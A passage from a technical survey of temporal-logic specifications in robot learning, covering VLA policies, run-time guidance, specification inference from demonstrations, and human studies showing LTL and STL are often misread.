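In the third and fourth rows of the table, the network imitated flights that satisfied the formula while maximising a smoothed robustness score. This raised the satisfaction rate well above that of imitation alone, but task success fell to 68.5% on formulas from training, and to 45.0% when the score had twice the weight.

Robustness keeps growing after the formula is satisfied. Suppose the formula requires x to stay at or above 2 and the drone has to visit a region at x = 2.5. A flight through the region has a margin of at most 0.5, so it scores worse than a flight that stays at x = 5, which has a margin of 3 but misses the region.

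The measured margins fit this explanation. On formulas from training, average robustness was 2.33 with the double weight and 0.81 for Logic-VLA, although Logic-VLA satisfied the formula more often. Logic-VLA's worst flight had a robustness of −1.62, compared with −5.79 for the worst flight with the double weight. Maximising average robustness rewarded large margins on flights that were already safe, and some flights still violated the formula badly.

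Logic-VLA avoids this because its preference for the satisfying flight has a fixed target and the satisfying flights are recordings of the drone doing its task. Innes and Ramamoorthy's 2020 loss also stops rewarding extra robustness once the rule holds, apart from the effect of smoothing. Wang and colleagues did not test a capped robustness score, so their results are evidence against maximising robustness without limit, but not against every use of it in training.

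### Graphs compared with text

A VLA already reads text, so the simplest way to give it a formula is to write the formula into the prompt. Wang and colleagues tried this with the same two training stages. On formulas from training, satisfaction was 66.5% with text and 82.0% with the graph. On formulas with new thresholds and times, it was 70.1% with text and 74.8% with the graph, so the graph's advantage shrank from 15.5 percentage points to 4.7.

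Much of the encoder's benefit came from learning to predict robustness. An encoder trained from random weights with imitation only reached 46.7% on formulas from training, slightly above the base policy's 41.3%, while the encoder pre-trained to predict robustness reached 61.7%.

Manipulation experiments also suggest that a formula graph doesn't help without suitable training. In *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the written instruction with a formula graph. They used CALVIN, a simulated tabletop benchmark in which a robot receives up to five subtasks in a row. A model with ordinary instructions completed 3.49 subtasks on average, and the same model with graphs completed 2.69. Pre-training on robot data with graphs raised this to 3.80, compared with 3.61 for a model given ordinary instructions and pre-trained on the same data.

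### GraF-VTA and repeated attempts

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) introduced GraF-VTA, which plans from images, the robot's state and a formula graph, without a written instruction. It carries out the first part of each plan, then replans from new images. It also keeps older images in coarser form, because the current view may not show which stage of the task the robot has reached.

In one test, a simulated vehicle with car dynamics had 128 tasks, each with its own formula. With one attempt per formula, GraF-VTA satisfied 17.2% of the formulas, and a version of Logic-VLA adapted to the vehicle satisfied 1.6%. With 1,024 attempts per formula, they satisfied 64.1% and 27.3%.

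The larger numbers count a formula as satisfied if any of the attempts succeeded. A planner that satisfied a formula once in 1,000 attempts would still have a 64% chance of being counted as satisfying it. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, this measures the range of candidates the planner can produce, not whether the robot would choose a good one. The relevant figure for a robot that has to act once is 17.2%.

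### Correcting actions at run time

Another approach leaves the policy unchanged and adjusts its actions as it generates them. In *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models*, Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja (2026) tested this on a simulated arm that picks up a can and drops it into a box. The formula required the can to stay within five degrees of upright. Human demonstrators had moved the can in various ways, many of which tilted it further.

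The policy outputs actions, but the formula is about the can's orientation. Zoellner and colleagues therefore trained a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action, on the policy's own training data. At each denoising step, the program

1. uses the world model to predict the states that the proposed actions would produce,
2. computes the robustness of these predicted states,
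3. works out how a small change to each action would change the robustness,
4. shifts the actions in the direction that raises it.

The policy then continues denoising from the shifted actions, which helps keep the result close to movements it has learned. After the last step, the program makes a few more corrections of the same kind.

| Method | Average tilt | Runs with a violation | Task success |
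|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 8.51° | 84% | 100% |
| Generate several proposals and pick the best | 8.42° | 82% | 98% |
| Guidance | 1.93° | 4% | 100% |

Picking the best of several proposals hardly helped, probably because few of them kept the can upright. Guidance can change the proposals themselves. Each method had 50 runs, so a 4% violation rate means two runs, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

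The method suits a rule such as "always upright" because the robot can check each short stretch of movement separately. It is less suited to a task with several stages, since the next few actions may not show whether the robot will eventually finish. Robustness also gives no direction for facts that are simply true or false. If "the light is on" scores 1 when true and −1 when false, the score while the light is off is −1 whether the hand moves towards the switch or away from it.

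A follow-up paper, *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (August, Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues, 2026), addresses both problems. A second network learns from the demonstrations which label change usually follows a given movement, and an automaton tracks progress through the task. Each automaton state has the value γᵈ, where d is the fewest transitions still needed for success.

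Suppose the robot has to turn on the light and then close the drawer, and γ is 0.9. The current state is worth 0.81, and the state after the light comes on is worth 0.9. A proposal with an 80% chance of leading to the light coming on scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81, or about 0.88. One with a 10% chance scores about 0.82, so the robot chooses the first.

Using a policy trained on six hours of people operating the robot freely in CALVIN, this controller completed six kinds of composite instruction in 94.3% of runs on average. Picking among the policy's proposals works here because they lead to different objects. For added rules about position, angle or the gripper, the controller also needed the robustness gradient, which raised the share of runs that completed the task and obeyed the rule from 14% to 92.7%. The controller looks only one event ahead, so it can't guarantee success. It also requires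 a known labelling function.

Guidance can also make the smallest sufficient correction instead of maximising a margin. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) does this for π₀.₅ with a rule that amounts to "always keep clear of obstacles", written as a barrier constraint rather than in temporal logic. At each generation step, a solver finds the smallest change to the planned actions that keeps the gripper clear. The robot avoided collisions in 82.8% of runs and completed the task in 81.6%. Correcting only the next action lowered these rates to 77.9% and 68.1%, because a robot that reacts late has to make a large detour or gets stuck. The obstacle positions came from the simulator, so the results do not account for perception errors.

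### New formulas and new states

Logic-VLA shows that a policy can follow formulas it wasn't trained on. Because the test flights started from a fixed distribution of positions that also covered the starts of the training flights, the results don't show that a formula helps in states absent from training.

The monitor applied formulas to recorded flights, and Logic-VLA's network learned from the results which actions go with which formulas and images. Logic-VLA doesn't evaluate the formula during flight, so in a part of the warehouse that no recorded flight crossed, the drone can rely only on this learned association. The 2017 method, by contrast, computed the probability of satisfying the formula in every state, including those without a demonstration.

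Run-time guidance falls in between. It evaluates the formula on states predicted from the robot's current state, so it can detect a coming violation even in an unvisited state, if the world model predicts correctly there. But the world model for the can was trained on the same demonstrations as the policy, and they contain no data for checking its predictions in states they don't cover.

Liu, Sun and colleagues distinguish between testing new formulas and testing familiar tasks in new environments or from new initial states. Only one of their benchmarks, with a Panda arm, tests new formulas. The test that came closest to measuring behaviour in unvisited states used LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. With the formulas unchanged, success fell from 95.8% on ten long tasks to 69.2% on versions with altered images and initial conditions. Some alterations, such as different lighting,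 affect only the images, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to unvisited states. Still, having the correct formula as an input was not enough to keep performance steady.

A formula can carry over better if a planner uses it with accurate object positions. In *STeP*, Torshizi, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model write an STL specification, from which a motion planner and controller computed the movements. They tested the system on LIBERO-PRO, which changes one aspect of a LIBERO task at a time. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes the usual LIBERO scores above 90% largely to memorisation. When the benchmark changed object positions, π₀.₅ succeeded in 17% to 38% of runs, depending on the set of tasks, and STeP succeeded in 54% to 85%.

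The planner and the position data may explain most of this advantage. In simulation, STeP gets the objects' positions directly from the simulator, and its planner computes a new path to wherever the object is. Torshizi and colleagues compared STeP with a version without STL, but only on other tasks.

More varied demonstrations can also help, without any formula. For *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) randomly rearranged LIBERO's scenes, adapted the recorded movements to the new positions, and trained on the 132,610 trajectories that succeeded in simulation. The policy also receives a list of object positions estimated from the images. The table shows success rates when the target object is moved along one axis of the tabletop.

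| Distance moved | π₀.₅ | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100% | 96.5% |
| 7 cm | 91.0% | 98.0% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 88.0% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 86.5% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 44.5% |

Singh and Kanjilal changed the data and the policy's inputs together, so the table doesn't show how much each change contributed. A policy that does well after an object has moved may simply have been trained on demonstrations with the object near its new position.

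### What a test in unvisited states would look like

Such a test would use the same formulas as in training but change where the robot starts. In the drone simulation, researchers could remove every flight that enters one part of a warehouse, retrain the policy on the rest and then start the drone in that part. They would have to remove those flights from all stages of training, including the encoder's. This would repeat the 2017 experiment, with its empty upper right corner, on a modern policy.

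The starts should lie at several distances from the nearest recorded state, and a planner should confirm that the robot can complete the task and satisfy the formula from each one. Otherwise, impossible runs look like policy failures. In the table above, half of the runs at 35 cm were impossible because the object was out of reach, and RageVLA succeeded in 83% of the others.

The main test would compare the same policy with and without the formula. Suppose that, far from the recorded flights, satisfaction falls from 82% to 60% with the formula and from 41% to 20% without it. The formula then still adds about 40 points. If satisfaction instead falls to 25% with the formula, the benefit has almost disappeared, and the policy can use the formula only near its demonstrations.

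Researchers would also have to check that the policy uses its formula. Fei and colleagues found that one VLA did about as well on a set of LIBERO tasks with a blank instruction as with the real one. When they changed the target object in the instruction, success fell almost to zero, and in the runs they examined the robot still tended to go for the original object. An equivalent check would be to start the drone twice from the same unvisited position, giving it a formula that requires a different route each time.

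Finally, the score should cover the whole run and require the robot to both complete the task and satisfy the formula. *SPECOLA* (2026), which evaluates robot policies with STL, re-examined 47 runs that a benchmark had counted as successes in a two-mug task. When the robot continued for another second, the goal stayed satisfied throughout in only 16 runs. In one run, the mug had touched the plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted it again.

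## Learning the specification itself from demonstrations

In the methods described so far, the formula comes from outside the demonstrations. Writing one takes effort and skill, so several research groups infer it from the demonstrations instead. Innes and Ramamoorthy object that this assumes the demonstrations already contain the specification. In their experiments, the demonstrated curves broke the rules the researchers added afterwards, so nobody could have inferred those rules from the curves.

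Even when the expert obeys a rule, the demonstrations may not reveal it. On the 3-by-3 grid with the red cell below the goal, the expert always walks along the top row. At least three formulas are true of every recording, but they have different consequences for a robot in the bottom right corner, where the expert never went:

| Formula | Robot in the bottom right corner |
|---|---|
| Eventually goal | May drive up through red, in 2 steps |
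| Not red until goal | Has to take the detour, in 4 steps |
| Top row until goal | Cannot satisfy the formula |

Each formula is stricter than the one above it. The last one fails in the corner because the robot is already outside the top row at position 0. Every action there has a satisfaction probability of zero, so the formula provides no basis for choosing between actions.

As with rewards, more recordings from the same starting point would not help to choose between formulas, so a method that returns only one needs another criterion for choosing it.

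### Preferring the strictest formula

*Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) uses a template with three parts: conditions that must always hold, subtasks the robot must eventually complete, and subtasks it must complete in a certain order. The designer supplies the candidate conditions and subtasks and their labels. The program infers which of them belong in the formula by combining each formula's prior probability with the likelihood of the demonstrations under that formula.

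The likelihood of a demonstration doubles with each condition in the formula, as long as the demonstration satisfies them all. A set of n conditions has 2ⁿ possible combinations of true and false. If all combinations were equally likely, a demonstration would satisfy every condition by chance only once in 2ⁿ times, so the program treats a long list of satisfied conditions as unlikely to be a coincidence.

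Suppose the candidates on the grid include "never red" and "always top row". Each has a prior probability of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) of being in the specification, and ten demonstrations multiply these odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The program therefore gives each condition odds of about 4,100 to 1, although the expert may have intended neither.

Shah and colleagues also tried a likelihood that ignores the number of conditions. It performed worse because it favoured simple formulas that ruled out very little.

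One test used 71 demonstrations of laying a dinner table with up to eight pieces, some of them in a stack that required a fixed order. The program always found the true formula with a prior that arranges the subtasks in separate chains. When the prior arranged them in branching trees, the program added a rule that the fork must come before the spoon, even after seeing all 71 demonstrations.

Four of the demonstrations broke this rule and 67 satisfied it. The designers had set the likelihood so that one violation cancels only four demonstrations that satisfy a rule. The four violations therefore cancelled only 16 of the 67, and the program learned people's habit of usually putting the fork down first as a requirement.

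*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula a high score if the expert satisfies it much more often than a robot moving at random would. The paper derives this score from the principle of maximum entropy, which here means assuming nothing about the expert beyond its success rate and the environment's dynamics.

For runs of up to four random moves on the grid, the chances are as follows:

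| Formula | Satisfied by chance |
|---|---|
| Eventually goal | 41/256 = 16.0% |
| Not red until goal | 39/256 = 15.2% |
| Top row until goal | 36/256 = 14.1% |

The expert satisfies all three formulas every time, so the one with the lowest chance rate scores highest. Each demonstration makes "top row until goal" 41/36, or about 1.14, times as likely relative to "eventually goal", and ten demonstrations make it about 3.7 times as likely. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that, in general, a stricter formula never scores lower than a looser one that accepts the same demonstrations.

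The result therefore depends heavily on the list of candidates. In the experiment, the formulas could refer only to four colours of tile, so they could not mention the "top row". The robot already had the task "recharge and avoid lava", and five demonstrations had to convey an extra rule, that a robot that has touched water must dry off before recharging. The program found this exact rule among 930 candidates in about 95 seconds.

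The learned rule could be combined with the existing task using only a logical "and". When IRL was used instead to learn a separate reward for each part and the two rewards were averaged, the robot no longer avoided the lava.

This model works only if the environment is deterministic or the expert plans all its actions in advance. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) extends it to an expert who reacts when the robot slips. The robot in the paper slipped to the left with probability 1/32. One demonstration failed because the robot kept slipping and ran out of time, but the program received the demonstrations without a label showing which one had failed.

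Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compared eight candidate formulas by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. The true formula scored 56 and a version without the drying rule scored 55, which makes the weaker formula nearly three times as likely. Duplicating two of the demonstrations in which the robot dried off reversed the order. The researchers consider prior probabilities essential for avoiding overfitting but leave open how to set them.

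### Assuming that the expert avoids unnecessary work

If the only requirement on a learned formula is that the expert's runs satisfy it, even a formula that is always true qualifies. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) therefore assumes that the expert also tries to keep some cost low, such as the length of the run. The expert's cost may be at most 1 + δ times the lowest possible cost of satisfying the formula. Any run whose cost is less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ must therefore violate the formula.

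Suppose the expert on the grid also starts once in the bottom right corner and takes 4 steps to the goal when 2 would be enough. With δ = 0.7, the value Chou and colleagues used for human demonstrations, the limit is 4/1.7, or about 2.35 steps. The two-step route is below the limit, so it must break a rule, and the only cell it passes through before the goal is the red one. This rules out "eventually goal", because the two-step route satisfies it. The new demonstration also rules out "top row until goal", because it starts outside the top row.

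The inference depends on how efficient the expert is. If δ is 1, the limit is exactly 2 steps, and the detour could be mere inefficiency.

The detour also doesn't prove that the rule is about red. Under the rule "visit the top centre before the goal", the shortest route from the corner is also 4 steps, and the walks along the top row fit this rule too. Telling the two rules apart would require a map with the red cell somewhere else.

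The program proposes a short formula that the demonstrations satisfy, then looks for a route that satisfies it at a cost below the limit. If it finds one, the formula is too weak, so the program adds the route to a list of those the true formula must reject and tries again. It allows longer formulas when no short one works.

From the walks along the top row alone, the program would return "eventually goal", the weakest of the three formulas, because no other route to the goal is better and no shorter formula explains the one taken. From the same recordings, the maximum-entropy method would choose "top row until goal", the strictest of the three, if it were a candidate. The results differ because the methods make different assumptions.

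In a simulation, Chou and colleagues had a robot visit a mug, a coffee machine and a goal in that order while avoiding obstacles. From one demonstration, the program did not learn that the robot must visit the coffee machine before the goal, because the optimal route passed the machine first even without that rule. In a second environment, the robot had to double back to the coffee machine before going to the goal. With both demonstrations, the program learned the whole task.

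The assumption also helps the program ignore habits that take no extra effort. In a test with a robot arm that prepares a drink, both human demonstrations passed through a region irrelevant to the task, and the learned formula did not include it. A rule such as "fork before spoon" would probably not appear either, unless putting the fork down first took extra effort.

### ILCL: letting the learner produce the failures

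Failed runs can rule out formulas directly, but asking an expert to crash a robot is expensive and may be dangerous. Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, have the learner produce the failures. The designer supplies a reward for the task itself, such as closeness to the goal, and the program alternates between two steps:

1. A genetic algorithm looks for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that as many of the learner's earlier runs as possible violate.
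2. A reinforcement learner trains a new policy to earn as much reward as possible while satisfying this formula. The program adds runs of the new policy to those used in the next search.

The genetic algorithm stores each formula as a tree, with operators at the branching points and comparisons such as "distance to red is above 0.2" at the leaves. It starts with simple formulas, then swaps subtrees between the best ones and inserts, removes or replaces operators at random. An optimiser adjusts the thresholds, and a penalty on size favours short formulas. The designer need not supply a template.

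In the second step, the policy acts in the product model, but the program evaluates the formula only at the end of a run, so it is hard to tell which action caused a violation. The program therefore spreads the penalty for a violation evenly over all the steps of the run and learns which steps tend to occur in runs that violate the formula.

ILCL also needs demonstrations in which the rule changes the expert's path. From the top left corner of the 3-by-3 grid, a learner without any rule would walk along the top row just like the expert, so no formula could distinguish their paths. From the bottom right corner, the learner would drive through red while the expert took the detour, and the genetic algorithm could use that difference.

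Cho and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, two of which were navigation tasks with different rules. One rule was to always avoid red and to avoid blue until reaching green, and the other was to visit red, green and blue in that order.

| Task | Demonstrations | New environments |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 20 | Workspace 1.5 times larger, with different coloured regions |
| Wiping a surface | 100 | Wavy surfaces |
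| Inserting a peg into a shallow hole | 100 | Hole tilted by 45° or 90°, instead of at most 10° |

In the new environments, nearly all the baselines broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of runs. The exception was Hier-AIRL, a form of IRL that divides a task into stages. Its violation rate on wiping was modest only because the robot often got stuck at the start. ILCL had the lowest violation rate in every task, though it still broke the rule in 63.3% of the peg runs.

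The violations in the peg task were small, but a run counts as a violation even if it breaks the rule only for a moment. The violations also seem to come more from the policy than from the formula. In one example from Cho and colleagues, only 11.2% of the peg runs that satisfied the learned formula broke the true rule. The overall violation rate was 63.3%, so if that example is typical, at most about 41% of all the test runs satisfied the learned formula. Cho and colleagues say that their training method softens the constraint in favour of reward.

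For the navigation task with a fixed order, the corresponding figure was 18.5%. The learned formula has slightly different thresholds from the true one. For instance, red counts as visited at a distance just under 0.061 in the learned formula, but the true one requires less than 0.06. A robot that skims the edge of the region can therefore satisfy one formula and violate the other.

The baselines also had disadvantages. Three of them learn constraints on single states and actions, so they could not express rules about the order of events. The two IRL methods had to learn both the reward and the rule, with extra features to help them, whereas ILCL was given the reward.

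Cho and colleagues trained a new policy in each new environment. Only the formula transferred, and the robot still had to learn by trial and error how to satisfy it. A real arm inserted the peg into holes at three new angles after four hours of training per angle, but Cho and colleagues give no success rates for it.

### Mining formulas from successes and failures

*Mining Beyond the Bools* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that learns from recorded failures as well as successes. In one test, FrozenLake, the player has to avoid holes in the ice, and the recordings contain only the coordinates of the player, the goal and the holes. The program first works out how the coordinates change from step to step, for example that a move adds or subtracts 1. It then looks for the smallest "eventually" formula and the smallest "always" formula that separate the successes from the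 failures. Another program turns the result into a controller.

From two successes and two failures, the program correctly learned "eventually goal", but also "never move up", which was true of both successes and neither failure. The resulting controller walked straight down into a hole. With this run added as a failure, the program learned to avoid two of the three holes, and the next controller fell into the third. After one more failure was added, the program learned the right rule.

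On the 3-by-3 grid, one recorded failure that goes through red would rule out "eventually goal". It would not rule out "top row until goal", because a run through red also leaves the top row. Ruling out the second formula takes a successful run that starts or strays outside the top row.

Kouteili and colleagues compared their program with methods that learn only from successes. The table shows how many games each won on 50 new boards with different positions for the holes and the goal.

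| Method | Recordings | Trained on one board | Trained on varied boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula mining | 12 successes, 12 failures | 50 | 50 |
| Behavioural cloning | 1,000 successes | 4 | 32 |
| Decision tree | 1,000 successes | 12 | 42 |
| Learned automaton | 1,000 successes | 21 | 42 |

The mined rule compares the player's position with the positions of the holes, so it still applies when the holes move. When the program had to work with the binary digits of the coordinates, it produced formulas such as "eventually, digit 1 of x is true", which fitted the recordings but had no useful meaning.

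The learned automaton in the last row comes from Alergia, an algorithm that builds a tree of all the recorded histories and merges branches whose continuations look statistically alike. This method doesn't need a formula, but it gives no guidance in states missing from the recordings, so the player moves at random there.

It is hard to tell how much of the miner's advantage comes from the failures, because Kouteili and colleagues did not test the miner without them or give them to another learner. The miner also had a planner and a ready-made comparison between positions, which the other methods lacked. But those methods were given the names of the actions, which the miner had to work out.

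A second game, CliffWalking, shows that failures don't guarantee a rule that transfers. The player has to walk around a cliff at the bottom edge of the board. When the cliff was one row high in every recording, the miner learned a rule about the bottom row and won only 17 of 50 games on boards with cliffs up to three rows high, which is about the share of boards expected to have a one-row cliff. When the recordings used varied boards, it won all 50. Behavioural cloning also won all 50 with 20 demonstrations, but got worse again with many more.

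### What remains of the claim about demonstrations

The methods that infer a formula sometimes recover the task exactly, but each relies on something besides the demonstrations: a template, a list of candidates, a limit on the expert's inefficiency, a reward or a set of failures. So the 2017 claim that demonstrations alone are not enough still holds, but the additional information doesn't have to be a formula written by a person.

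Innes and Ramamoorthy's objection holds for rules that the expert broke or that did not affect what the expert did. It is too strong for rules that force an efficient expert into a detour, because the detour is evidence of the rule. A designer who wants the robot to infer a rule should therefore record the expert where obeying it is inconvenient, preferably in more than one environment.

An inferred formula contains no information beyond the recordings and the assumptions used to interpret them. But people can read it more easily than a learned reward or a network, which is its practical advantage. For example, someone who sees the mistaken rule "never move up" can delete it before the robot walks into a hole.

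## When the specification is incomplete, wrong or misread

If the designer knows the transition probabilities and has written the whole task as a formula, a planner can compute a policy without expert demonstrations. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) describes software that works this way. It divides a continuous system into finitely many cells, translates an English sentence into LTL, combines the formula's automaton with the cells and computes a controller. The controller satisfies the formula from every starting state for which the program finds a solution.

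Using a formula to guide behaviour in states the expert never visited only works as intended if the formula contains the whole task. But people forget clauses or write formulas that don't match what they meant, and detectors mislabel states.

### What demonstrations add to a formula

Demonstrations can still show which policies people prefer among the many that satisfy the specification. For example, people may prefer a longer route on a better road to the shortest route, which is an easy default.

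Demonstrations also help when the robot doesn't know the transition probabilities and must learn by trial. Li, Ma and Belta (2018), in *Automata Guided Reinforcement Learning With Demonstrations*, trained one arm of a Baxter robot to reach a red, a green and a blue disc, either in that order or in any order. The reward came from the automaton and grew as the gripper approached a disc that would advance the task. For each task, people guided the arm through 50 demonstrations of about 12 seconds. The program first learned to imitate these, then continued with reinforcement learning while lowering the weight on imitation from 0.8 to 0.1.

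The robot learned both tasks with and without demonstrations, but it learned faster and its progress varied less with them. The table gives the average number of steps the finished policies needed. Runs ended after 100 steps.

| Learner | Fixed order | Any order |
|---|---|---|
| Formula and demonstrations | 36.5 | 34.3 |
| Formula only | 35.7 | 34.1 |
| Hand-written reward and demonstrations | 100 | 93.2 |
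| Hand-written reward only | 99.6 | 95.5 |

The comparison with the hand-written reward is not quite fair, because that reward depended on which discs the robot had already reached, but its policy worked in the original MDP and had no record of which ones those were.

The demonstrations hardly changed the finished behaviour. At 20 steps per second, the robot completed the task in less than two seconds, while the people had taken about 12. Li and colleagues note that the discount favours the policy with the fewest steps, so the demonstrations helped the robot find a solution but did not teach it the people's pace. If a designer wants the robot to keep a preference from the demonstrations, the final objective has to include it.

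### A formula without the "avoid red" clause

Demonstrations can also convey requirements that nobody wrote down. In *Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information*, Wen and colleagues removed "avoid red" from the formula for their ten-by-ten map, trained a policy and scored it on the full task. Overall, it did only slightly worse than the policy trained with the complete formula. The robot had learned from the expert to stay off red when it started from most cells. It did much worse from some cells close to obstacles, such as the one in row 7, column 5.

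One likely reason is that the policy is random and gives every move some probability. If a robot next to a red cell enters red 5% of the time, it fails 5% of the time when it has to pass one such position and about 19% of the time when it has to pass four.

The good overall result is a little surprising, because the learner had found practically no penalty for red when it used likelihood alone. The robot may have avoided red mainly by joining the demonstrated routes, which never cross it. If so, it had learned the expert's routes without learning that red is forbidden, and nothing would keep it out of red on a new map.

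Wen and colleagues add that demonstrations can fill such a gap only if the features are expressive enough. This condition is hard to meet because their program normally derives the red feature from the automaton, and the automaton for the shortened formula has no transition that depends on red. A designer therefore has to supply the feature separately, and would think to do so only if they already suspected that red matters.

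### Missing clauses that need memory

Some omissions cannot be fixed by any choice of rewards. Suppose the designer of the six-cell task forgets green 2 and writes only "visit green 1, then yellow, and never enter red". The expert still goes left to green 1, back to the centre, right to green 2, back to the centre and down to yellow.

The automaton for the shortened formula records only whether the robot has visited green 1, so the expert's second and third visits to the centre have the same product state, (top centre, green 1 visited). But the expert goes right on one visit and down on the other.

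A reward that depends on the product state and the action has to be the same on both visits, whatever the weights. The robot never reaches yellow if it always goes right, and it skips green 2 if it always goes down. The policy that best fits the recording chooses right or down with probability 1/2 each, so it completes the real task only half the time.

"Avoid red" is different because a cell's colour doesn't depend on what happened earlier, so a penalty for entering the cell can express the rule. Whether the robot still has to visit green 2 depends on its history. To recover that requirement, the learner would have to infer a larger automaton, not just new weights. A designer can look for a warning sign, though. If the expert repeatedly takes different actions in the same product state, the formula may be missing a clause. (The expert may also simply not care which action it takes.)

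### The pouring robot

A formula can include every clause its writer thought of and still permit behaviour the writer didn't expect. Innes and Ramamoorthy taught a PR-2 robot to pour rubber ducks from a cup into a container. The demonstrator, working by remote control, often tipped the cup too early because the distance was hard to judge from afar. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore added the advice "don't tip the cup until you are close to the container". The formula requires the cup to be nearly upright whenever the gripper is far from the container and not below it.

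As one might expect, the robot held the cup steady for somewhat longer, correcting an early wobble and delaying the full tip. It also moved the cup close to the container sooner. An "if" rule restricts behaviour only while its condition is true, and this condition becomes false once the cup is close. By approaching early, the robot could stay closer to the demonstrated movement and still obey the rule.

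Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the rule. If the aim is to get the ducks into the container, arriving early works as well as keeping the hand steady. If the person also wanted a slow approach, as with a cup of hot tea, it would be a fault, and the formula would need another clause about speed. Innes and Ramamoorthy present the result as an example of how declarative rules work. They don't report how many ducks the robot spilled, so the smaller violation doesn't show that the pouring improved.

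Other conditional rules have worse loopholes. Under "if a glass is nearby, move slowly", a robot could push the glass away and then speed up. The pouring rule doesn't apply when the gripper is lower than the container, so a robot that held the cup low enough could empty it anywhere.

The printed formula also differs from the advice, because "always" applies only to the condition. It means "if the cup is always far away and not below the container, it must be upright at the start". Any run in which the cup comes close at some point satisfies this, including the demonstrations that tip the cup early. The program probably used the intended version, because the movement learned without the rule had a violation of 0.0833, which should have been about zero under the printed formula.

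### Errors in the labels

Even a correct formula is evaluated on the robot's labels, which may be wrong. Suppose a detector labels 5% of red cells as white, and the robot's route passes ten red cells. If the errors are independent, the detector labels all ten correctly with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one red cell is white on the robot's map.

A missed cell doesn't always lead to a violation, since the planned route may not enter it, but the formula no longer keeps the robot out. Suppose the program calculates a satisfaction probability of 0.96. If every miss led the robot into red, the real probability would be 0.96 × 0.60, or about 0.58. The proof behind the 0.96 would still hold, because it covers only the model as labelled.

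Lowering the chance of any miss along the route to 1% would require a detector that misses at most about one red cell in a thousand. A second, independent look at each cell would reduce the chance of missing that cell to 0.25%, and the chance of any miss to about 2.5%. But errors often have a common cause. If glare hides either all ten cells or none, the chance of a miss is only 5%, but a miss then leaves all ten cells off the map, and a second look from the same place won't help.

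Researchers often avoid this problem in experiments by giving the robot accurate positions. For example, Li and colleagues tracked the three discs with a motion capture system.

### How often people misread temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how well people understand LTL. The project began when two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake, and nobody in the audience noticed it.

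In the first round, 90 students helped produce the questions. Three more groups then translated short statements between English and LTL. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

| Group | English to LTL | LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers with prior exposure to LTL | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students | 47% | 24% |

Writing formulas, which designers have to do, was harder than reading them. The most common writing mistake was leaving out an "always" (G). For example, "once x happens, y holds forever" needs two, G(x → G y). With only one, G(x → y), y has to hold only when x does.

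Many people also thought that "x until y" is true if x holds forever and y never happens. Nine of the 11 students in the last group made this mistake when translating formulas into English. The same misreading appears in the robotics papers by Innes and Ramamoorthy and by Djeumou and colleagues.

Even Greenman and colleagues, in their study, wrongly describe one of the students' formulas, G(red) U ¬red, as impossible to satisfy. By the standard definition of "until", the formula is true whenever the red light is off at the start.

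In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell what a specification guarantees. The 62 participants, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, saw maps of a capture-the-flag game, each with an STL specification for the blue team. In each of 30 cases, they had to decide whether every plan that satisfies the specification wins, some such plans lose, or no plan can satisfy it.

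On average, they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time, but because half of the specifications were valid, always answering "valid" would be right about 50% of the time.

Participants also tended to accept specifications, which is the more dangerous bias. When a specification allowed the blue team to lose, they misjudged it more often than not. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Presenting the specification as indented English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference.

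Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed temporal logic is interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on people other than its authors. This weakens the argument that people can correct a learned formula by reading it. A short mistaken rule such as "never move up" may be easy to spot, but a gap in a longer specification is not.

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's performance by making them work through examples. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications in a similar game with only two possible answers. Two groups had to draw trajectories to support each answer, and one of them also learned whether its trajectories satisfied the specification.

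| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but drawing took about twice as long. In the group without feedback, 34% of the trajectories broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. Drawing a few examples also doesn't test every plan, so a participant may miss the one that loses.

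People do better when the task is easier. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports that people without training in logic could read and form queries in finite-trace LTL through an interface, and that they did significantly better than the 25% expected from guessing. Their task was to describe behaviour they wanted to see, which is easier than predicting everything a specification allows.

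### Templates and translation by language models

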